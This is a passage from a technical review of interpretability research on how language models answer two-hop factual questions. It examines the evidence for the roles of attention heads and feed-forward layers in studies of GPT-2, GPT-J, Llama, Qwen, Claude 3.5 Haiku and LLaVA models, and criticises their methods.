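where α_h(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to position j, v_h(j) is the value vector at j, and W_O^h is the head's share of the module's output matrix. Because this is a sum over positions, researchers can work out how much of a head's output comes from each of them. A head that carries King through the *Misery* prompt should take something that identifies him from the bridge position and write it at the answer position, and the answer should depend on it. If the head matters just as much for "The nationality of Stephen King is", it belongs to ordinary recall, and its importance reveals nothing particular about two-hop questions.

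### Edges and heads in GPT-2 Large

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao and colleagues examine GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 36 layers of 20 heads) as groundwork for a knowledge-editing method called MCircKE. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the feed-forward layers and each head's weight matrices. An edge joins two nodes if one's output contributes to the other's input through the residual stream.

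Patching every edge separately would take far too many runs, so they estimate the effects from gradients. They pair each two-hop prompt with a corrupted one of the same form. For example, a prompt that asks who leads the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen has a counterpart about Lionel Messi. The score of edge e is

φ(e) ≈ (x_e^clean − x_e^corrupt) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(x(k/m))/∂x_e, for k = 1, …, m

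Here x_e is the activation passing along the edge, L is the loss, and x(k/m) is the input a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Zhao and colleagues use m = 5.

The intermediate steps matter because a single gradient can miss an important edge. Suppose an activation rises from 0 in the corrupted run to 2 in the clean run, and the output rises by the same amount until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The true effect is 1. The gradient at the clean end is 0, so a score based on that point alone would be 0. The gradients at activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4, which gives a score of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

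Summed over 100 randomly chosen two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the scores form three bands. In layers 0–10, feed-forward layers dominate, which Zhao and colleagues link to recall of the first fact. Feed-forward layers form a second cluster around layers 17–22, which they suggest may be related to combining the facts. In layers 29–35, both attention heads and feed-forward layers score highly. Attention does not stand out in the middle of the network, where Li and colleagues found it most effective in LLaMA-2-7B. But the scores ignore sign, so an edge that lowers the probability of the right answer counts as much as one that raises it.

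They also compared a two-hop question about the developer of the game *Crysis 2* with the matching one-hop question about Crytek, its developer. The components active only in the two-hop run are mostly in the middle and late layers. A single pair is weak evidence, though, and a longer prompt with an extra relation would probably activate additional components even if the model didn't have to infer a bridge entity.

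The test of individual heads covered all 720. Zhao and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt, restored the output of one head to its clean value at every position, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this recovered:

IE(h) = (m_restored − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

The quantity m is the pre-softmax score of the right name minus that of the corrupted prompt's name. They calculated each head's effect on the bridge entity and on the final answer, and averaged each effect over 100 cases. For 54 heads, at least one average reached 0.01. They call a head bridge-dominant if its effect on the bridge entity is more than twice its effect on the answer, and final-dominant if the reverse holds.

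| Type of head | Number | Median layer (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge-dominant | 14 | 23 |
| Both | 31 | – |
| Final-dominant | 9 | 31 |

Only 1.6% of random reassignments of the labels would produce a gap of eight layers or more between the medians. The order is consistent with a model that finds King first and his nationality later, but Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the bridge entity with a separate prompt that contains only the first hop. In the running example, that prompt would be "The author of *Misery* is", and King would be the final answer. The 14 heads therefore help the model answer a one-hop question, and nobody has shown that they carry King when the model works on the two-hop prompt.

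The gap does suggest that GPT-2 Large brings out the answer to the full question later than the answer to its first half. But this delay could reflect the kind of fact involved rather than chaining. Running the same test on the second hop alone, "The nationality of Stephen King is", would help distinguish the two explanations. If the heads for that question also centred on layer 31, the delay would not be due to chaining.

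The 31 heads that affect both targets are ambiguous in another way. Because the experiment restores a head's output at every position, a head that only gathers the words of a title at its last token would improve both answers. The cut-off of 0.01 is also low, since a head needs to recover only a hundredth of the difference to reach it. Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking whether GPT-2 Large answered the sampled questions correctly, so the heads may distinguish King from another author in runs where the model gets neither author's nationality right.

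Small effects of this kind depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Mazaheri repeated one patching experiment with four different pairings of prompts, testing 42 components each time. Between 15 and 23 components had a statistically significant effect, depending on the pairing, but only 14 had one in all four. Ten of the 12 components whose results varied most were individual heads with small effects. The split into 14, 31 and 9 might therefore be rather different with other corrupted prompts for the same questions.

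### How Kim and colleagues chose their heads

Kim and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B provide much stronger evidence that some heads matter for two-hop recall. Their "bridge routing heads" are meant to carry an already resolved bridge entity to the final answer. Whether the heads do this depends on how the team selected them.

They used questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", where the bridge entity is Canada and the answer is Ottawa. For each language, they kept only the questions for which the model could recall both facts, and they excluded shortcuts as Biran and colleagues did. In English, Llama answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 two-hop questions correctly, or 35%.

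To score the heads, they multiply each head's output by a factor m_h, normally 1, and calculate how strongly the loss responds to a small change in it:

I(h) = |∂L/∂m_h| at m_h = 1

They do this for the first-hop question (FH), the two-hop question (TH) and the second-hop question (SH), which names the bridge entity. After standardizing each set of values over all heads, they combine them into

score(h) = z(I_FH) + z(I_TH) − z(I_SH)

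The idea is that a chaining head should matter when the model has to infer Canada but not when the prompt names it. But the first-hop question, "What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?", involves no chaining, because Canada is the answer and no later step uses the name.

For each language, Kim and colleagues took the highest-scoring 10% of heads in Llama and 13% in Qwen. Heads that appeared on all five languages' lists became candidates for the general set. For each language other than English, they then took the top 4% of the remaining heads as candidates for a language-specific set. They kept a candidate only if replacing its output with its average value made the right answer less probable. They also filtered the language-specific candidates by using Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity.

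| Set | Llama: scored, after ablation, after Patchscopes | Qwen: scored, after ablation, after Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| General | 191, 70, not applied | 175, 42, not applied |
| Korean | 204, 114, 8 | 204, 122, 87 |
| Chinese | 204, 115, 11 | 204, 93, 38 |
| Japanese | 204, 114, 31 | 204, 111, 28 |
| Spanish | 204, 120, 9 | 204, 107, 31 |

The scores are consistent across languages. If the five lists were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of the 5,120 heads to appear on all of them by chance. Kim and colleagues had kept the names in English in every question, which might have made the lists more alike, so they repeated the scoring with translated names. About 70% of the general candidates appeared again.

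Passing the ablation filter is weak evidence about any single head. A head with no real effect would pass about half the time, because random variation would make the right answer slightly less probable in half of the cases. Of the language-specific candidates, 46–60% passed, compared with only 37% of the general candidates for Llama and 24% for Qwen, perhaps because a general head had to pass in several languages. The score uses the absolute value of the gradient, so a harmful head scores as highly as a helpful one, which partly explains the low pass rates.

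The general heads clearly matter as a group. Replacing all of them increased the negative log-likelihood of the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as replacing random heads from the same layers. These ratios make the effect look more dramatic than it is, because replacing the random heads did almost nothing. Qwen in Spanish had the highest ratio but the smallest increase, and the right answer kept about 43% of its probability. The increase was largest for Llama in Korean, which had the lowest ratio, and there the answer kept about 13%.

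### Do the heads serve chaining or recall in general?

Random heads are a weak control for a claim about the bridge entity, because ablating any heads the model needs to answer questions would hurt performance more than ablating random ones. Single-fact questions would be a more informative comparison, but Kim and colleagues report the group ablation only for two-hop questions. If ablating the 70 heads in Llama hurt performance just as much on questions like "What is the capital of Canada?", the heads would be part of ordinary recall.

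Their own check of the score gives reason to suspect this. When they ranked the heads by the two-hop term alone, the ranking was nearly the same as with the full score (a rank correlation of 0.962), and the general candidates included 84–89% of the original ones. Dropping only the first-hop term leaves the two-hop minus the second-hop value, the contrast that most directly separates an inferred bridge entity from a named one. With that ranking, the correlation fell to 0.328, and only 26–35% of the original candidates remained.

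A short calculation suggests why. Let a be the correlation, over all heads, between importance for the first-hop question and importance for the second-hop question. Suppose that importance for the two-hop question has the same correlation b with each of them. Because all three terms are standardized, the correlation between the full score and its two-hop term is

1 / √(3 − 2a)

and a value of 0.962 requires a to be about 0.96. If b is about 0.85, the same assumptions give a correlation of 0.33 for the version without the first-hop term. For a fourth version, which counts the second-hop term twice, they give 0.38. The published values are 0.328 and 0.388. The match is only approximate evidence, since the published figures are rank correlations averaged over several sets of heads. It nevertheless suggests that almost the same heads matter for "Who wrote *Misery*?" and "What is the nationality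 of Stephen King?", so that adding one term and subtracting the other nearly cancels both.

In Kim and colleagues' check, the two-hop term alone yields 305 general candidates in Llama, about 60% more than the 191 from the full score. They argue that the score's two other terms narrow this pool to the heads specific to chaining. The terms do narrow it, but only an ablation on single-fact questions could show that the remaining heads are more specific to chaining than the ones removed.

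High scores also don't guarantee large effects. For each of nine tasks, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) takes the ten heads with the highest routing scores in a model with 1,024 heads, using a different score from that of Kim and colleagues. Of these 90 selections, 31 in one version of the model and 46 in another were among the 100 heads whose ablation changed the loss most. Picking heads at random would have produced about nine, so the score was still useful.

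### What the Patchscopes filter adds

The filter meant to establish whether the heads hold the bridge entity doesn't apply to the general heads, which have the strongest effects. For the language-specific heads, it reads the hidden state of the whole layer. In both models, this state combines the output of the layer's 64 heads with everything written by earlier layers, so if the reading produces "Canada", any of those components may have supplied it.

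A head passes if the name appears anywhere in the generated text in at least one attempt. Requiring three successes reduces the number of language-specific heads from 59 to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen. Requiring five leaves one in Llama and ten in Qwen. Kim and colleagues think a lenient standard is appropriate for confirming heads that have already passed the ablation filter, but that filter removed only about half of the candidates.

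Some of the published successes are also easy to explain without recall. In three of the eight examples, the bridge entity shares a surname with the person in the question. The reading produced "Margaret Thatcher" from a question about Mark Thatcher's mother and "Albert Einstein" from one about Elsa Einstein's husband. The third question is about James Sirius Potter. If the hidden state still contained the surname, it could lead the second run to the more famous person with that name.

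The heads' location is another reason to doubt that they carry a resolved entity. In Llama 3.1 70B, most of the general and language-specific heads are in layers 14–38 of 80. In the closely related LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge entity at the bridge position in layer 27 on average. Many of the heads therefore act before the name is usually readable, and may help the model find Canada rather than pass it on. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the heads are most common in layers 47–57, so their depth differs even between models of similar size.

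Kim and colleagues looked for heads because the effects of swapping attention activations varied more between pairs of languages than the effects of swapping feed-forward activations. This holds for the overall change in the output probabilities, where the feed-forward curves for different pairs had an average correlation of 0.989 in Llama and 0.936 in Qwen. But when they measured the effect on the score of the model's original first choice, the feed-forward correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.13, below those for attention (0.18 and 0.34). If variation between languages identifies the modules responsible for the reasoning, this second measure would point to the feed-forward layers.

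### What amplification repairs

Doubling the output of the general heads corrected up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. Kim and colleagues conclude that the signal is present in failed runs but is given too little weight. However, the size of the heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between successful and failed runs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs may instead have pointed in the wrong direction, in which case it is unclear why doubling them would help.

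Doubling the heads also caused errors on 10.5% of the questions Llama had previously answered correctly and 12.7% of those Qwen had. Both models still improved overall on an equal mix of previously right and wrong answers, where Llama gained 90 correct answers and lost 22, while Qwen gained 57 and lost 24. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Doubling the language-specific heads helped less, correcting 5–17% of all the failures in their language.

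None of this shows whether the heads carry the bridge entity or the answer. One could replace the output of the general heads on the Harper question with their output on a question about a French citizen, and see whether the model answers "Paris". One could then change the French citizen question to ask for the currency instead of the capital. If the answer still became "Paris", the heads would be carrying France, and later layers would be selecting its capital. If it became "euro", the heads would be carrying the answer.

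### A comparison with the bridge entity named

The missing control exists for questions whose facts are in the prompt. In *Read the Route*, a paper on searching document collections, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in Qwen3-4B that connect the description in a question with the name in the accompanying passages. One of their questions is "Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?", and the passages identify the author as Pope John XXIII.

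For each head, they calculate what share of its output at a word of the question comes from mentions of a candidate entity. With M_e for the positions of those mentions, the share is

s_h(t, e) = ‖Σ_(j in M_e) α_h(t, j) W_O^h v_h(j)‖ / ‖o_h(t)‖

Eight of the model's 1,152 attention heads, all in layers 18–22 of 36, were best at singling out the right entity on 600 automatically generated questions. Liu, Tang and colleagues call these addressing heads, and tested them on 304 two-hop questions, first as written and then with the bridge entity named. The table shows how often the model answered correctly after the researchers replaced the outputs of various heads with average values.

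| Heads replaced | Bridge entity described | Bridge entity named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| Eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Addressing heads, at the description only | 27.0% | – |
| Addressing heads, at as many other words | 37.2% | – |
| Eight random heads in layers 18–22 | 36.1–38.1% | 59.5–61.2% |

Without the addressing heads, the model scored 20.4 percentage points lower when it had to work out the bridge entity and 8.9 points lower when the question named it. The difference of 11.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 19.1, so it is probably real but may be small. The model also needs these heads to some extent when the name is given, so they are not exclusively for bridge entities.

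Most of the damage came from the words of the description, which correspond to the bridge position in the *Misery* prompt. The heads' output at the last word of the question was much less informative about later hops. In three-hop questions, when Liu, Tang and colleagues used the scores at every word, the correct second bridge entity was among the five highest-scoring candidates 85.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% when they used only the last word. A search that examined heads only at the answer position would miss much of this work.

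These heads copy a name from a passage in the prompt. The *Misery* prompt has no such passage, so a head can't copy King's name until the model has recalled it from its weights. It is an open question whether the same eight heads matter for recall, but this would be easy to test by repeating the ablation on the questions without the passages.

### Heads that bring content to the end of the prompt

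The two-hop recall experiments mostly did not examine how the intermediate fact reaches the end of the prompt. Mazaheri traced an unstated intermediate fact to that position in a different task. The model sees a short table that assigns a symbol to each of four languages, followed by a passage in one of them, and must name the symbol for that language. If the passage is in Japanese and the table pairs Japanese with K, the answer is K. "Japanese" is the intermediate fact here, as King is in the *Misery* question. But the model infers the language from the passage and finds the symbol in the table, so it does not recall either fact from memory.

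Mazaheri replaced activations at the last tokens of the prompt with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language, then used a Jacobian lens, the readout that Zahedi and colleagues used on Gemma, to measure how far the new language rose in the ranking of possible tokens a few layers later. In layer 39 of 64, replacing the attention output raised the new language's rank by a factor of about 40, and replacing the whole hidden state raised it by a factor of about 80. Replacing the feed-forward output lowered it. Replacing the attention output had a far smaller effect when the prompt contained the same table and passage but asked whether the passage included a question mark. Attention in the middle of this network thus brings in the intermediate fact when the task requires it.

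On one measure, head 15 in that layer had the same effect as the entire module. But that measure compresses differences near the top of the ranking, and two other heads each had about half that effect. In a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, head 15 had only about a fifth of the effect of the whole hidden state, and no head dominated. So even within one model, a head that carries one kind of intermediate fact does not necessarily carry another.

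Replacing the attention output or head 15 affected the answer much less than it affected the readout. In 80 pairs of prompts, replacing the whole hidden state at layer 39 made the model switch to the symbol for the new language 29 times. Replacing the attention output did so once, and replacing head 15 never did, even though all three interventions moved the readout by nearly the same amount. Replacing the attention output did make the new symbol more likely, but only by about a seventh as much as replacing the hidden state. Finding "Stephen King" in a head's output would therefore not show that the head has much influence on the answer.

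Mazaheri also replaced all attention and feed-forward outputs in layers 36 to 42 together, an intervention similar in form to the six-layer swaps in LLaMA-2-7B. This raised the rate of switching by only 2.5 percentage points, within the range of chance, while replacing the hidden state at layer 42 raised it by 42.5. One explanation is that outputs from another run fit badly with the hidden states of the run they are inserted into. If so, a swap can understate the importance of the modules it tests.

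In earlier work from July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported heads that relay such readable content between positions, and found that removing these heads disrupts behaviour that depends on that content. According to Mazaheri, Gurnee's team chose the heads from the model's weights and removed them at every position, so the damage may partly come from what a head writes about the token it is already at. Their causal results are also for closed models, so outside researchers cannot check them in the same way. Mazaheri does not link these heads to two-hop recall.

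For facts recalled from the weights, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) identifies the layers in which heads must read the bridge entity, without relying on scores for individual heads. The experiment puts a description such as "the author of *Misery*" into the second-hop question. At the description's last token, it replaces the hidden state with one from the sentence "This is about Stephen King". The replacement works only if it happens by the middle layers, because the second hop starts to read the entity there. In a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, the reading continues until layer 24, and cutting attention to the bridge position from that layer on left the answers intact.

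This agrees reasonably well with Gemma-3-4B-it, where the answer depended on the hidden state at the bridge position up to layer 24 of 34. Researchers could search for the heads more directly by cutting the attention from later tokens to the end of "the author of *Misery*", one head at a time, in the layers where the reading takes place, and then repeating the test with "Stephen King" in place of the description. Heads that matter only with the description might have a role specific to inferred entities, while heads that matter in both tests would be part of the mechanism for recalling single facts.

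## What do the feed-forward layers do in each hop?

An earlier component must recall King's name from the title before an attention head can carry it to the answer position. On the usual account, feed-forward layers at the bridge position recall the name, and deeper feed-forward layers then supply his nationality. The evidence is better for the first hop than for the second.

### From *Misery* to King

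The first hop resembles ordinary one-hop recall because the prompt names the novel. In GPT-2 XL, early feed-forward layers supply most of the associated words that become readable at a subject's last token. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the bridge position by about layer 9 on average in every model they tested except the largest. In layers 0–10 of GPT-2 Large, feed-forward layers dominate the attribution scores for two-hop questions.

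These findings are consistent, but the first comes from prompts with a single fact, and a Patchscopes reading combines the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. A more direct test would be to set the early feed-forward outputs at the end of the title to zero and check whether King still appears in the Patchscopes reading. It is also unclear how much the word "author" matters. The early layers may add King whether or not the prompt includes that word, along with other things associated with *Misery*, such as its publisher and the film. Applying Patchscopes to "the publisher of *Misery*" would show whether King still appears.

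*Too Late to Recall* (December 2025) offers causal evidence from models that accept pictures. The LLaVA models in this study join an existing language model to an image encoder, whose output replaces some of the text tokens. If a user shows such a model a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in, the model has to recognize the glacier before it can recall Argentina. A language model given the glacier's name can start recalling facts at once.

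The study compared 14 vision-language models with their underlying language models. Where no separate language model existed, it compared the model with itself when given the name in text. Each model answered 1,000 questions from a pool of 15,000 about Wikipedia images, not counting questions whose picture it could not identify. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture than with the name. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, with and without written reasoning.

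| Vision-language model | Name given | Picture given | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

In the language models underlying the three LLaVA models, the important modules were early attention and feed-forward layers at the entity's name and middle-to-late modules at the end of the prompt. In the LLaVA models themselves, which received a picture, only the later modules were important. To test whether the missing early feed-forward outputs caused the LLaVA models' errors, the researchers selected 100 questions per model that the LLaVA model got wrong and its language model got right. They stored the language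 model's feed-forward outputs at the entity's name from a range of early layers and inserted them into the LLaVA model.

A picture has no token that corresponds to "Glacier", so they used gradients to estimate where inserting the feed-forward outputs would most favour the language model's answer. On average, inserting the outputs there corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% at random positions. Copying whole hidden states at the picture's tokens from later layers back to earlier ones corrected 13%.

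The feed-forward outputs at a name therefore carry enough information to change the answer, even in a different model. But the comparison with random positions is biased in the method's favor. The language model had answered all these questions correctly, so searching for a position amounted to searching for where the outputs best promoted the right answer. The researchers also chose the best layer range after seeing the results, and they report no matching test with attention outputs. On the other hand, training had changed the language model inside each LLaVA model, so some of the inserted outputs may no longer have suited the layers above them.

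In the paper's terms, recognizing the glacier is the first hop and recalling Argentina is the second. For the *Misery* prompt, the patching result applies mainly to the first hop, in which the early layers receive the name of the novel and must recall its author. It applies to the second hop only by analogy. When a language model identifies King halfway through the network, its early layers have already run, as they have when a LLaVA model recognizes the glacier late.

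To check that recognition comes late, the researchers trained linear classifiers on hidden states to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones, while in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high throughout. However, the hidden states came from the question's tokens, not the picture's, so the late rise might show when attention moved the object's identity to those tokens rather than when the model first computed it.

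Writing out the reasoning should help if the main problem is late recognition, because the early layers can process the name once the model has written it. With written reasoning, Pixtral-Large came within one percentage point of its language model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its deficit. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points even though its classifiers were accurate from the start, so written reasoning must also help for other reasons.

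### From King to his nationality

Zhang and colleagues claim that GPT-J retrieves the second fact in feed-forward layers 17–21 at the answer position, using the bridge entity that has accumulated there. This order is plausible because King's name peaks at this position in layers 15–17, before the answer peaks in layers 21–24. GPT-J computes attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel from the same input, so a feed-forward layer can use only what attention added in earlier layers, which by layer 17 would usually include the name.

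Their evidence comes from a variation on the experiment that erased the name from the hidden state. This time they made the same edit to the output m_l of one feed-forward layer, again aiming to lower only the scores of the name's tokens. They then applied the output matrix to the altered vector m*_l and calculated

IE_m = p(o2 | m_l) − p(o2 | m*_l)

where p is the probability obtained by reading that one feed-forward output with the logit lens. In the earlier experiment, they had measured the answer's probability after the last layer, so the rest of the network could respond to the change. Here nothing in the network acts between the edit and the measurement. The feed-forward layer has already produced its output, and the next layer has not yet received it. The experiment can't show that this layer, or any later one, used King to find his nationality.

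If the edit works exactly as intended, the effect should not be positive. Suppose the logit lens gives King a probability of 50%, the United States 10% and all other tokens 40%. Removing King without changing the other scores would raise the United States to 20%, because the probabilities must sum to one. The effect would be −10 percentage points, which the published figure would show as zero because Zhang and colleagues set negative effects to zero. Any positive effect must therefore come from unintended changes to other scores.

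Such changes are unavoidable because the output vectors of different tokens overlap. Suppose the vectors for "King" and "United States" have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.2. An update along the "King" vector that lowers the score of "King" by 10 then also lowers the score of "United States" by 2. This reduces the weight of "United States" relative to an unaffected token by a factor of e², or about 7.

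In the hidden-state experiment, Zhang and colleagues compensated for this overlap. They can't have done the same here, because they measured the answer's probability at the edited layer, and full compensation would have made every effect zero.

As a control, they erased a randomly chosen token instead of the bridge entity and saw negligible effects at every layer. This shows that not every edit of this form lowers the answer's probability. But the effect could still come from overlap between the output vectors of the bridge entity and the answer, because a random token is much less likely than "Stephen King" to have an output vector close to that of "United States". Erasing the name of another American novelist would again be a better control.

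The effect's location in layers 17–21 may still be informative. An answer can lose only as much probability as it had, so the effect suggests that feed-forward outputs there already give the answer some weight. These layers might be retrieving the answer from King, or strengthening one that attention has brought from the bridge position. Researchers could distinguish these cases by removing King from the layers' input and checking whether their outputs still favour the United States. Zhang and colleagues repeated the original experiment on LLaMA-2-7B and again found an effect in deeper feed-forward layers, but this doesn't address the problem with the measure.

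The hidden-state experiment supports the claim better, since erasing King in layers 17–19 lowered the probability of the answer at the end of the network, even with compensation. But it doesn't distinguish feed-forward layers from attention. Zhang and colleagues' edits to GPT-J's deeper feed-forward layers offer some further support, although an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the fact. The second hop may also happen at a different position in other models. In Gemma-3-4B-it, changing the state at the city's name usually changed the capital, while the same change at the last token rarely did. Any feed-forward layers that supply the capital in that model may therefore act at the bridge position.

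### Texas between Dallas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined both hops in more detail in a much larger network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Zahedi and colleagues later used the same prompt with Gemma.

Single neurons in a feed-forward layer often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers from 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. A feature might respond to mentions of Texas or push the model towards naming a capital. For each prompt, the researchers kept the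 model's original attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges. They removed the weaker nodes and edges and grouped related features by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

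A graph of this kind describes the substitute network, which may differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that call for a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features that call for a capital made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

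Suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas run and activating the California features from the matching Oakland prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places outside the United States, though some needed stronger activation. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect changing the state to produce the corresponding capital.

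Some of the agreement between the graph and these tests was guaranteed, because the method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to match the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which were not guaranteed to match. They also report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that a large model can chain two facts this way, but not how often it does.

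The graph seems to show feed-forward layers recalling both Texas and Austin largely because the method makes features only from feed-forward outputs. Attention appears only inside the edges, where each head applies a fixed linear transformation to the information it carries. Some heads in GPT-2 and GPT-J map a subject to its attribute through their own weights. If a head turned Dallas into Texas this way, the graph would show an arrow from the Dallas features to the Texas features and no separate node for the head.

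Attention patterns are also fixed in advance, so the graph can't explain why a head looked at "Dallas". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts, and they extended the method to fill the gap. Their version calculates how much each head contributes to an edge. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t in the next layer, head h contributes

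a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the features' activations, v_s and v_t are their directions in the residual stream, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The term in brackets measures how well the head converts the source into the target, and the last term is the head's attention weight between the two positions.

To explain an attention weight, researchers can expand the score that a head computes before the softmax into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. In the Dallas prompt, this could show whether a head reads from "Dallas" because Texas features are active there or merely because Dallas is a city. The routing would depend on the first hop only if the Texas features were the reason.

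Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives "grand" as the opposite of the French word "petit". In the original graph of this computation, features for "small" led directly to features for "large". Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited number of attention heads, which appear to help turn a concept into its opposite. Heads might do something similar for a relation such as "capital of".

However, the extension takes its features from the residual stream instead of the feed-forward outputs, so the contributions it calculates for the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. This makes it less informative than the original method about feed-forward layers, though it is more informative about attention. Neither method fairly compares how much the two contribute to a hop.

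*automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to group features in attribution graphs automatically, tested on two prompts about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, an open model. The replacement score, which measures the share of influence from prompt to output that passes through the selected features, averaged 0.53. Nearly half of the influence therefore took other routes, so even a readable graph of a simple question can leave out much of what the network does.

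### Can a network store facts without feed-forward layers?

A transformer could store the fact that King is American in its feed-forward weights, its attention weights or its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked out how small networks could store facts in the embeddings. They considered N subjects and R relations, and randomly assigned one answer to each subject-relation pair. The network receives a subject and a relation, such as "King" and "nationality", and must output the answer.

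Their constructions all store the facts in the subject's embedding. The embedding consists of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes the answer for its relation as 6 log₂ N numbers, each +1 or −1. With N = 4,096 subjects and R = 16 relations, each block has 72 numbers and the embedding has 1,152. The rest of the network only has to select the block for the relation in the query.

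In the first construction, a feed-forward layer makes the selection. Attention first brings King's blocks and the number of the requested relation together in one vector. For each block, the layer computes a penalty f that is 0 if the block belongs to the requested relation and at least 2 otherwise. It then replaces every number v in the block with

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When f is 0, +1 stays +1 and −1 stays −1. When f is 2 or more, both brackets are negative inside, so the result is 0. Adding the blocks together leaves only the code for "United States".

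The second construction has no feed-forward layer. It uses R attention heads, one for each relation, and each head can read only its own block of the subject's embedding. The head for nationality attends to "King" if the relation in the prompt is nationality. Otherwise it attends to the relation token, which has only zeros in those blocks, so the head writes nothing.

Another version without a feed-forward layer uses only two heads per layer but needs more layers. The first layer copies all the blocks to the relation token, and each later layer erases half of those that remain. With 16 relations, this takes five layers.

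Feed-forward layers are therefore not necessary for recalling a single fact, at least in this simplified setting. However, neither the attention layers nor the feed-forward layers store any facts in these constructions, because the embeddings already contain the answers. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer with random, fixed embeddings can store all N × R facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. The number of weights it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

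For two-hop questions answered in a single pass, Ravfogel and colleagues give two constructions, both with two layers and both with feed-forward layers:

- In one, each feed-forward layer is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of subject and relation. The first layer turns *Misery* and "author" into King, and the second turns King and "nationality" into the United States.
- In the other, the embedding of *Misery* already contains the answers to every two-relation question about it, which means 256 answers for 16 relations. The feed-forward layers only discard the irrelevant ones, so the network need not represent King at any point.

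The second design presumably doesn't need feed-forward layers either, since picking one of 256 stored answers is the same kind of task as picking one of 16. But its embeddings grow rapidly with the number of hops. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a network answering in a single pass can't keep both its embeddings and its other weights small. One layer is enough if the model writes out each intermediate answer, because after writing "King" it can look up King's embedding in the next step.

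These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer networks with a feed-forward layer on 4,096 subjects. The networks could learn 16 relations perfectly with vectors of 128 numbers when training could change the embeddings, but needed vectors of 512 numbers when the embeddings stayed at their random starting values.

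They next checked whether the feed-forward layer had learned the facts or only how to select them. They froze the network, invented a new set of facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded the new answers in the form the network had learned to use. The frozen feed-forward layer answered many of the new questions correctly. In networks trained with fixed random embeddings, the same procedure gave results close to chance. So a feed-forward layer may store facts or only select them, depending on which other parts of the network are trained.

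The errors also differed. One network, whose embeddings were too small for all the facts, reached 59% accuracy, and 84% of its errors were true answers to a different question about the same subject. In a network with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy (55%), only 39% of errors were of this kind. If a model often answers with a different fact about the same person, that might therefore be a sign that it stores facts in this way.

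Unlike these small networks, trained language models usually represent "Stephen King" with more than one token, so no single row of the embedding table can hold all the facts about him. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that something similar to their subject embeddings may form in the middle layers instead. They trained linear probes on five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to find facts about a subject in its hidden states.

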